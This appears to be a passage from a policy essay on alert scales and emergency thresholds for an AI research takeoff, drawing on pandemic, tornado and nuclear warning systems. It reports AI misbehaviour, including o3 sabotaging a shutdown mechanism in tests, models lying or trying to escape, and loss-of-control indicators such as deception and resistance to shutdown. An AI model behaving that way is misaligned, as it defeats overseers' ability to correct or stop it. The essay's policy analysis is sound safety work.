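In 2009 the World Health Organization (WHO) used six phases for pandemic influenza. Phase 4 meant sustained spread within communities, Phase 5 meant such spread in two countries in one WHO region, and Phase 6 meant the spread had also reached another region. None of these definitions depended on how ill people became.

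WHO declared Phase 6 for the H1N1 virus on 11 June 2009, although most cases were mild. Some governments had vaccine contracts that took effect at Phase 6. The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe later accused WHO of poor transparency, and other critics pointed to its advisers' ties with drug companies. In 2011, independent reviewers found no evidence of wrongdoing, but they criticised WHO for making the phases needlessly complex and for lacking a consistent measure of severity. In 2013 WHO adopted four simpler phases and told countries to base their actions on their own risk assessments.

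An AI scale based only on the pace of research could fail in the same way. Research could double its pace while people could still monitor and correct the models, and METR found catastrophic risks to be low in the summer of 2026. But the danger of faster AI research may be unclear at first, just as nobody knows how severe a new disease is in its first weeks, when mild cases go uncounted and deaths have yet to occur. Speed alone should therefore be enough to justify modest precautions, while the most drastic measures should usually also require evidence that people are losing control of the models.

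WHO also has a formal declaration for any disease, the "public health emergency of international concern", which the director-general makes after hearing from a committee of experts. On 23 January 2020 the committee was divided over the new coronavirus. The director-general did not declare an emergency then, but the committee's members asked WHO to consider an intermediate level of alert. The director-general declared an emergency a week later.

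Under amendments to the health regulations that took effect in September 2025, the director-general can declare a "pandemic emergency" when a disease is spreading widely, overwhelming health systems and causing substantial disruption, or is at high risk of doing so. This added a level above the existing declaration but none below it, so it would not have solved the committee's problem in January 2020. The United States rejected the amendments, which shows that governments can opt out of an international scale.

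### Tornadoes and false alarm fatigue

American forecasters issue a tornado *watch* when conditions favour tornadoes, often across many counties and for several hours, and ask people to stay alert and review their plans. When somebody has seen a tornado or radar indicates one, they issue a *warning* and tell people to take shelter immediately.

About three in four US tornado warnings are false alarms, and the average warning comes only around ten minutes before the tornado. Forecasters could reduce false alarms by demanding stronger evidence, but they would then miss more tornadoes. *Long-Term Performance Metrics for National Weather Service Tornado Warnings* (Brooks and Correia, 2018) shows that both happened after about 2012, when forecasters put more emphasis on avoiding false alarms.

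A well-run warning system can have a high rate of false alarms. If an action is worth taking at a 5% probability, 19 out of 20 alerts issued at exactly that probability should turn out to be false. Officials who set up an AI alert scale should explain this when they publish it, because people may otherwise see the first few false alarms as proof that the scale doesn't work.

False alarms can do harm if people stop listening. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) found that American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of recent warnings had been false. A one-standard-deviation rise in that share increased expected deaths by 12% to 29% and expected injuries by 14% to 32%, after accounting for other differences between the tornadoes and the places they hit.

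Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) found little sign that false alarms make people ignore warnings in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, which drew on four surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern United States. Residents thought warnings were more accurate than they were, and the actual rate of false alarms in their county did not predict whether they took protective action. People who believed that false alarms were common were more likely to take shelter.

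Simmons and Sutter's evidence seems stronger, because they counted deaths and injuries while the surveys relied on people's own accounts of what they did. But places with many false alarms may differ in ways the study could not measure. False-alarm fatigue is probably real, although its size is uncertain.

Alarm fatigue may matter less for an AI alert that goes to a few dozen managers and officials, who can find out why each alarm was false. Duty officers kept holding display conferences after thousands had revealed no attack. Fatigue would be more dangerous for a public alert or for an order that disrupts a whole industry. If a false alarm made people less willing to obey the next order, and this raised the harm in the earlier worked example from 30 to 40, the threshold for an emergency order would rise from 33% to 40%.

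### Stepping down

Raising an alert is often easier than lowering it, because the official who lowers it takes the blame if something then goes wrong. From 2002 to 2011, the United States used a five-colour scale for terrorism alerts. The national level never fell below yellow, the middle colour, so people soon learned nothing from a yellow alert. The system that replaced it used alerts with expiry dates.

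In other systems, too, someone has to decide whether to extend or end an alert. A tornado warning usually lapses within an hour unless forecasters issue another. WHO's temporary recommendations lapse after three months. Under 1980 guidance for nuclear plants, operators who ended an Alert were to brief outside authorities and to send a written summary within eight hours.

A level can also change too often. If a scale moves up when research reaches twice its old pace and down when it falls below that, readings of 2.1, 1.9 and 2.1 would change everyone's instructions three times. The threshold for stepping down should therefore be lower than the one for stepping up, for example two consecutive readings below 1.6. For the same reason, the bomber crews had an intermediate stage in which they waited in their aircraft with the engines off, so they could respond quickly if the warning returned.

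### Published alert scales for AI

The most complete published AI alert scale comes from the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, borrow a method that intelligence agencies use to warn of attacks. They list seven indicators that people may be losing control of AI, including deception, resistance to shutdown and unauthorised acquisition of resources, and use them to define these levels:

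| Level | Main condition |
|---|---|
| 0, baseline | Nobody has observed any of the indicators |
| 1, low | They appear only in research or controlled tests |
| 2, medium | They appear sporadically in real use, or several studies find the same one |
| 3, high | Several real incidents show a consistent pattern, or two indicators appear together |
| 4, severe | Incidents are widespread, three indicators appear together, a system conceals its actions strategically, or it does measurable harm |
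| 5, emergency | Control has fundamentally failed, corrections don't work and harm is spreading |

The scale usefully distinguishes theoretical signs from documented ones, and it rates several signs in one system as more serious than the same signs spread across many systems. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* presents the levels as a guide to when policymakers should intervene.

The scale would be a poor alarm for a takeoff, however, because it tracks misbehaviour rather than the pace of research. A company could triple its pace of research with obedient models and remain at Level 0. The scale also rates behaviour partly by whether it happens in a test or in real use. In one set of experiments that Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cite, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 trials, which counts as Level 1 because it happened in a test. They do not say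 which category covers a model used only by a company's own researchers, although a takeoff would probably begin with such a model.

The upper levels are also hard to apply. The description of Level 4 lists several conditions but does not make clear how many must be met. Either a single fraud by an AI agent or the attack on Hugging Face could count as measurable harm. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues decline to say which level applied when they wrote. They also do not say who should declare a level, which specific actions should follow or when the level should be lowered. They acknowledge that by Level 4 dangerous systems may already be in use on a large scale, so most useful preparation would have to happen earlier.

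Other proposals supply some of the missing parts:

- *When should an AI incident trigger an international response* rates harm on a five-level scale, but also treats a near miss as grounds for an alert if it reveals a risk that other developers share. The missile false alarms show why this is sensible, since they hurt nobody and still led to important repairs.
- *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) combines a graded account of how people might lose control with plans for emergency response, testing and monitoring.
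- Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, call for detailed emergency protocols before a serious failure happens.
- China has added AI to its existing emergency system. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) reports that the national plan released in February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes, cyberattacks and epidemics.

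Two developers proposed thresholds in November. OpenAI's limits on AI capabilities could change as safeguards improve, according to Anews. Changing the limits is reasonable for deciding when to build a stronger model, but it makes alerts harder to compare from year to year. Amodei wants a qualified government agency to set the thresholds, but Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that he does not propose any values. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) argues that defining an unacceptable level of risk forces people to decide how much risk they will accept, which neither company has yet had to do in public.

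### What does not carry over to AI

Weather forecasters can adjust their thresholds by comparing thousands of past warnings with what happened next. Nobody can do this for an AI takeoff, because none has happened. Forecasters learn within an hour whether a tornado warning was right, while an AI alert might stay unresolved for a year. If research slowed after a Level 3 alert, observers could disagree about whether the alert had been false or the response had worked. Whoever runs an AI alert scale should therefore treat its first thresholds as guesses and set a date for revising them.

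AI takeoff warnings also lack independent sources of evidence, because one company's measurements of acceleration tend to rise together. A second source would have to rely on different people and data. It could be a government test of the unreleased model or a similar measurement at another developer. The alert scale should require two such sources to agree before expensive action, as missile warning did with heat sensors and radar.

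Measures can also reach their upper limit. At Chernobyl in 1986, many of the radiation meters could not read above 3.6 roentgens an hour, and early reports gave that figure although levels in some places were thousands of times higher. METR's time horizons have run into the same problem, and Understanding AI could not tell whether the apparent acceleration up to Claude Opus 4.6 was real or a statistical artefact. A reading at the top of the scale should never count as steady. Until evaluators have harder tests, it would be safer to treat such a reading as one alert level higher.

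Companies can also influence their own readings. Nuclear plant operators have some room to do this, because NRC rules leave them to classify an emergency, but they work from fixed action levels and physical instruments, and federal inspectors are based at the plant. An AI developer can choose the benchmark, the baseline and the staff who interpret the result. Even a well-designed alert level is of little use if nobody has the job of declaring it. In August 2026 the campaign group ControlAI relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had dismantled the team that assessed whether its models had reached dangerous thresholds (Bilge, 2026, *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI*).

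Finally, declaring an alert level could lead rival developers to speed up, as could a leak, whereas a weather warning does not affect the storm. The declaration could therefore go first to the government and to evaluators at other developers, and be published after a short, fixed delay. Keeping the level secret permanently would be worse, because outsiders could not tell whether the agreed actions had been taken.

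### An illustrative four-level scale

The scale below is an illustration, not an official or tested system. "Pace" means a developer's rate of progress, adjusted for growth in computing power, relative to its own average from March 2024 to October 2025. Fixing those dates would stop the developer from choosing a more convenient baseline later.

Embedded evaluators would report the pace every month. The head of a government testing agency would then have seven days to declare the alert level, even if the evidence was still incomplete. A company could put itself on a higher level, but not a lower one.

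The actions follow the earlier worked examples, which started from a 10% probability of takeoff. A doubling of the pace raised the probability to about 25%, enough for a researcher to change projects or for a narrow 14-day order. A tripling raised it to about 53%, enough for a wider emergency order. The government column assumes that Congress has passed the necessary powers, most of which federal officials lack today.

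| Level | Sign | Developer | Government | Researcher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Watch | Pace reaches 1.5 times the baseline | Pause briefly to check safeguards; keep each new model out of AI research for 14 days | Request the full data; test unreleased models; draft possible orders | Record unexplained speed-ups and ask a manager about them; learn skills for urgent safety work |
| 2. Alert | Pace reaches twice the baseline | Limit the computing power of research agents; delay the next large run until evaluators have checked its safeguards | Restrict the newest model's use in AI research for 14 days; brief Congress and other developers | Consider replacing long projects with shorter ones; give evaluators any evidence for or against acceleration |
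| 3. Emergency | Pace reaches three times the baseline, and a second independent source agrees | Stop using the newest models for AI research; move staff to safety and security | Issue a temporary order covering every developer near the same level; contact other governments | Help to test safeguards; report to a regulator if the company hides or ignores the reading |
| 4. General emergency | Pace reaches five times the baseline and is still rising, or people can no longer follow or stop the research agents | Halt frontier training and all AI research except safety work; secure the models' weights | Extend the halt to all frontier developers, with regular renewal; seek matching halts abroad | Help to restore control; consider going public, without revealing methods, if authorities know and do nothing |

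To leave Level 1 or 2, a developer would need two consecutive monthly readings at least a fifth below the threshold it had crossed. This rule would not work at Levels 3 and 4, because stopping the research would itself lower the pace. The agency should instead lower the level only after evaluators have confirmed that people can follow and correct the research agents, and a small restart has not set off the acceleration again. Government orders would lapse on fixed dates, but the level would stay in place until the agency published its reasons for lowering it.

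METR's central estimate of 1.9 would have put Anthropic at Level 1 in November 2026. If the agency raised the level whenever evaluators could not rule out a doubling, Anthropic would have been at Level 2, because METR's range ran from 1.3 to 3. That lower standard would suit Level 2, where a false alarm does limited harm. If the agency also applied it to Level 3, the very top of METR's range could have been enough to stop Anthropic's most capable models from doing AI research.

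## One signal followed through all three decisions

The following case is invented. On 1 January a frontier developer finds that its research is running at 1.5 times the normal pace, after allowing for growth in computing power. The pace then doubles every three months. At that rate, research would speed up from the normal pace to ten times normal in ten months. Chan and colleagues estimate about a year and a half for fully automated research, so the invented case is faster than they expect.

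Everyone starts with a 10% probability that a takeoff is under way and uses the thresholds from the earlier worked example. A reading of 1.5 is 1.5 times as probable in a takeoff as without one. A reading of 2 is 3 times as probable, a reading of 2.4 is 5 times, a reading of 3 is 10 times, and a reading of 4.8 is 30 times. Each ratio accounts for all the readings so far, so nobody multiplies the ratios together. The government gets a summary every three months, and the engineer sees mainly her own team's work. The example also assumes that Congress has already passed emergency powers that federal officials don't have in reality.

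| Date | Pace | Company | Government | Engineer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January | 1.5 | First reading; 14% | No news; 10% | Her experiments finish sooner; 12% |
| 8 February | 2 | 25% | No news; 10% | AI agents plan many of her team's experiments; 22% |
| 1 March | 2.4 | 36% | No news; 10% | Other teams tell her the same; 31% |
| 1 April | 3 | 53% | First summary; 36% | A colleague shows her the company's readings; 53% |
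| 1 June | 4.8 | 77% | Full readings; 77% | 77% |

### When each crosses its threshold

A company that counted everyone's losses would already have paused briefly, because its threshold for a pause is 4.8%. This company counts only its own losses, which raises the threshold to 50%, and it reaches that threshold on 1 April. It has just sent its summary to the government, and its managers decide to wait for an answer.

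The engineer passes 20% in early February and moves to a project that tests whether people can still follow what the research agents do. Her threshold for going public is 50%, or 67% if the news would also make rivals speed up. On 1 April she is between the two, and she knows officials now have the summary, so she waits as well. She passes 67% only shortly before the government acts, when a warning would add little. If the law had protected people who report only acceleration, her threshold would have been about 25%, and she could have told a regulator by 1 March.

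The government hears nothing for three months, then receives the summary, which reports a tripled pace. Officials can't check how the company measured it, so they give it half the weight the company does. They have some reason to be careful. Salvaggio (2026) notes in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* that Anthropic commissioned METR's real study and that METR has close ties to the industry.

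Officials put the probability of a takeoff at 36%, above the 33% at which an emergency order is worth issuing. But the law in this case requires them to find that a takeoff is more likely than not, so they spend two months getting the full readings and order a halt on 1 June.

### The price of delay

After t months, the pace of research is 1.5 × 2^(t/3) times normal. The last column of the table shows the total progress by then, in months of research at the normal pace.

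| Time to report | Time to act | Pace when the government acts | Progress since 1 January |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three months | Two months | 4.8 | 14 months |
| Three months | One week | 3.2 | 7 months |
| 15 days | Two months | 2.7 | 5 months |
| 15 days | One week | 1.8 | 5 weeks |

The slowest route lets the company make more than a year of progress before anyone outside can stop it. Speeding up only the report or only the decision cuts that progress by at least half, but the government can act while research is still close to its January pace only if both are faster.

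A fast report is of little use, though, if officials' only power is the broad emergency order. After the January reading, the probability is 14%, far below the "more likely than not" that the order requires. The company's readings don't pass 50% until 1 April, so even with a 15-day report and a one-week procedure, the order would come around 23 April, when the pace would be 3.5 times normal. To act in January, officials need a smaller power, such as the 14-day limit on using the newest model in AI research, which was worth imposing at a probability of about 5%.

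The table also assumes that the company can measure its pace instantly. If the first reading took 11 weeks, as METR's study did, the fastest route would end at 3.2 times the normal pace instead of 1.8, and the slowest at 8.5. If measurement were instant but the pace doubled every six months instead of every three, the fastest route would end at 1.6 and the slowest at 2.7, so delay would matter much less.

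The government acts last because it has a high standard of proof and a slow procedure, so its smaller steps should have their own thresholds. In the earlier calculation, an investigation was worthwhile from about a 2% probability of takeoff. If sending inspectors does harm of 1 when there is no takeoff and brings a benefit of 15 when there is, the threshold for sending them is about 6%. If drafting an order in advance wastes staff time worth 0.5 when there is no takeoff and brings a benefit of 20 when there is, its threshold is 2.4%.

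Officials started at 10%, so they could have taken all these steps before the first reading. Regular data would have removed most of the three-month wait, and a drafted order would have removed much of the two-month wait. But none of these steps slows research by itself, so someone must also have the authority to act on what the inspectors find.

### If the signal is false

Now suppose the January reading comes from a one-time gain, such as better coding tools, and the pace stays at 1.5. Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist, describes a similar disappointment in software. A year earlier, many people had expected output to explode once AI could write nearly all the code. Many companies have since reached that point, but they ship software only moderately faster.

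Bad measurement could also produce a false signal. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, calculated that Anthropic's eightfold rise in code implied that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' output. This assumes that each line of code is as good as before, and some of his colleagues disagree. A company that used such a figure to measure its pace of progress would also ignore every bottleneck outside coding.

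The fast government would limit the newest model on 23 January and let the limit lapse on 6 February, after inspectors found that people could still follow and correct the research agents. If the model accounted for the whole speed-up, research would run at the normal pace for those 14 days, and the company would lose seven days of normal progress. With twenty such false alarms, it would lose 20 weeks of that progress. The engineer would lose some months on her old project.

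After that, the pace would return to 1.5 and stay there. If an unchanged reading is half as likely in a takeoff as without one, two such readings would lower the company's estimate from 14% to 4%. The slow government would see a steady pace in April and do nothing, so its slowness would keep one company from losing a week of research.

A false alarm at a higher level would do far more damage. Suppose the reading rose to 3 because the models had improved mainly at tasks that are easy to check. A 90-day halt on six developers would take away a combined 18 months of research. An employee who had gone public could lose her career over a mistake, and people would be slower to believe the next warning.

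Even a short order can have lasting effects. In *Why I'm Happy the US Government BANNED Claude Fable*, the podcaster Liron Shapira called the reasons for the June 2026 order against Anthropic "boneheaded" but welcomed the order as proof that governments can pause AI. One of his interviewers replied that such unstructured regulation looked selective and almost vengeful, and would make people in the industry distrust the government. If officials need developers to share evidence voluntarily, that distrust could delay the government's response to a real takeoff.

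### One trigger for everyone

On 1 April, the company and the engineer both waited for the government. People who want a single public trigger argue that separate thresholds make such waiting more likely. They want every developer and government to make an if-then commitment, which here means promising in advance to take an agreed step if an agreed sign appears.

Competition makes the waiting worse. *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) points out that no company wants to slow down first, even if all of them think a slowdown would be safer. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes a statement by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become commonplace until shared safety bars existed.

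A shared trigger would have helped in the invented case. In the earlier calculation, joint action cut a self-interested developer's threshold for a brief pause from 50% to 20%. The company would then have paused by 8 February, at twice the normal pace, instead of reaching its threshold in April, at three times the normal pace. A trigger that applied to everyone would also make favouritism harder. Chan and colleagues warn that a poorly designed power could let a government slow research at every company except a favoured one.

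Companies could also abuse such an agreement. The Irish Times' *‘I told you so’ will be too late* (2026) supports slowing down but acknowledges the suspicion that industry leaders want a "cosy cartel" with captured regulators. Amodei's proposal to let leading companies agree on limits to the rate of progress invites the same suspicion, so a government or an independent body would have to decide what triggers the limits.

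The main difficulty is that no single level suits every action. If the trigger were a doubled pace, everyone would act on 8 February, when the probability was 25%. That is late for a brief pause and early for an emergency order or a public disclosure. Everyone can use the same measurement with different thresholds, as in the alert table, which lists different actions for the company, the government and the researcher at each reading. Nobody then has to wait to see what the others will do. But an error in a shared measurement could mislead everyone at once, so the table requires a second source at Level 3.

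People who disagree about much else do support one red line. *Iron Makes Iron*, a personal essay by an OpenAI employee in November 2026, supports worldwide laws and norms against letting AI control the development of its successors with little or no practical human oversight. The essay also warns that fear of recursive self-improvement could lead to bans on useful research. Narayanan considers fully closed-loop self-improvement a better target for regulation than computing power or harm. He also quotes OpenAI as saying that nobody should pursue it until it can be done safely.

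Such a red line could work as a common trigger because every developer would take the same step, which is to keep people in control. But it would not replace the earlier steps. In the invented case, research could be running at 4.8 times the normal pace on 1 June without any developer having crossed the line, because people could still be directing it.

### Acting without waiting for signs

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, wants an immediate halt to the development of more capable general AI. *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues against waiting.

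Its first argument is that clear warnings may never come. Harm may not grow in proportion to capability, so AI could look fairly harmless until shortly before it became uncontrollable. People also get used to warning signs. When models lied or tried to escape in tests, observers could say it happened rarely or only in contrived conditions, and the next attempt was no longer news.

A disaster might not help either, because the AI that caused it would probably be relatively weak, and people could draw the wrong lesson. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, developers might argue that they needed to build better AI quickly to defend against the next one. The supplement compares this with COVID-19. Researchers still debate whether the pandemic began with a laboratory leak, but that possibility did not lead governments to ban research that makes viruses more dangerous.

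Developers may also be unable to learn much from a warning. After a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA's engineers understood the spacecraft well enough to trace the probable causes and change the design. When a model misbehaves, its developer usually retrains it until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding out exactly what went wrong.

Events since August 2025, when MIRI wrote this, only partly support it. OpenAI and Anthropic did pause some of their work after the attack on Hugging Face, and members of Congress did introduce a bill within two days of OpenAI's disclosure. But Congress had passed nothing by December 2026. The Week's *Tech leaders, lawmakers call for AI slowdown* reports that President Trump called the warnings of catastrophe "a hoax" and that House Speaker Mike Johnson said industries could "self-regulate".

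The invented case also favors waiting, because the pace rises smoothly and leaves months to respond. If the pace doubled every two weeks, even the 22-day route would end at about 4.5 times the normal pace. Signs help only if they appear early enough for someone to act before the danger arrives.

How much evidence a person needs also depends on how likely they thought a takeoff was beforehand. The next table uses the company's full readings to show when each measure first becomes worth taking.

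| Starting probability of a takeoff | 14-day limit on the newest model | Emergency order |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 8 February | 1 June |
| 10% | Before the first reading | 1 March |
| 50% | Before the first reading | Before the first reading |

Someone who starts at 50% can support the emergency order without waiting for the readings, but someone who starts at 2% should wait until June. MIRI's argument that signs will be unclear does not by itself justify a halt, because an unclear sign leaves the sceptic at 2%. A halt needs a separate argument that the danger is already probable, or that halting would do little harm if it were not. The argument for preparing now is much stronger, because it holds for anyone who thinks good evidence might come late.

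Other proposals would also slow AI without waiting for a sign of takeoff. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a plan for the United States and China to agree to a verified slowdown, which would spread the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of a year. Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* reports on a paper by more than two dozen researchers who want chipmakers to produce only chips that can run existing models but can't efficiently train new ones. The resulting pause in training would last about ten years.

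The ten-year pause would let people keep using today's AI, but it is meant to be hard to reverse, so a mistake could last the full ten years. Justifying it therefore requires a much higher probability of danger than justifying a 14-day limit. The pause would also take time to set up, so a government that waited until the pace tripled before starting could not have it ready by June.

### Whether emergency measures would do more harm

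Narayanan and his colleague Sayash Kapoor reject drastic measures for almost the opposite reason. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that AI will change society gradually, as electricity and the internet did. They also argue that measures against an uncontrollable superintelligence could worsen ordinary dangers. Limiting powerful AI to a few companies, for example, would concentrate power, leave fewer people able to study the models and let one flaw affect everyone who relies on the same system.

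They also reject the method behind the thresholds used here, because estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe lack any firm basis and vary by orders of magnitude. The effects of a policy are uncertain too, and it may be unclear even whether the policy would help or harm. They add that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

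"AI as Normal Technology" favors resilience, which means preparing society to limit and recover from harm whatever its cause. Many of its proposed measures, including early warning systems, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and more technical expertise in government, would help whether or not AI turns out to be a normal technology. The paper also calls for policymakers to be ready to change course.

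In May 2026 they extended the argument in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*. They consider a measure more extraordinary, and harder to justify, if it:

- acts against expected harm instead of demonstrated harm
- restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm
- bypasses the normal process of government

They warn that such measures tend to expand. Nuclear controls have required decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, although enriched uranium is hard to get. They expect governments to need ever stricter rules for AI because it has no comparable physical bottleneck and other developers can match the best models within months. The United States once restricted encryption software because criminals might use it. Courts and the executive branch later rolled back the limits, and encryption became the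 basis of online banking and shopping.

This is a good argument against keeping an existing capability secret forever, but it is less convincing against a temporary limit on AI research inside one company. Better defences for hospitals and power grids would reduce the harm from misuse, but they would not help people understand research that was moving too fast to follow. Resilience would also become harder to achieve if AI progress outpaced those defences.

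Another objection, from *AI is not normal technology*, is that gradual early effects do not prove that AI will remain like earlier technologies. In both versions of the invented case, the company's January reading is 1.5, and only later readings differ. The sceptics may still be right about what comes next. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam calculates that AI's feedback on its own development would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. But he admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress, and he wants better data.

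People who reject probabilities also have to decide on 23 January whether to limit the newest model, and either choice implies a probability. Their objection is more useful as a warning against drastic orders that depend on one disputed number. Someone who starts at 2% and someone who starts at 10% would both support the 14-day limit by 8 February, but they would disagree about the emergency order for another three months.

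Those two measures also differ on Kapoor and Narayanan's three marks. Both act before anyone has shown harm, which is the first mark. The 14-day limit has only that one, because it applies to the company whose own research is accelerating and uses a power Congress granted in advance. A halt on every developer under a stretched reading of an old emergency law would have all three.
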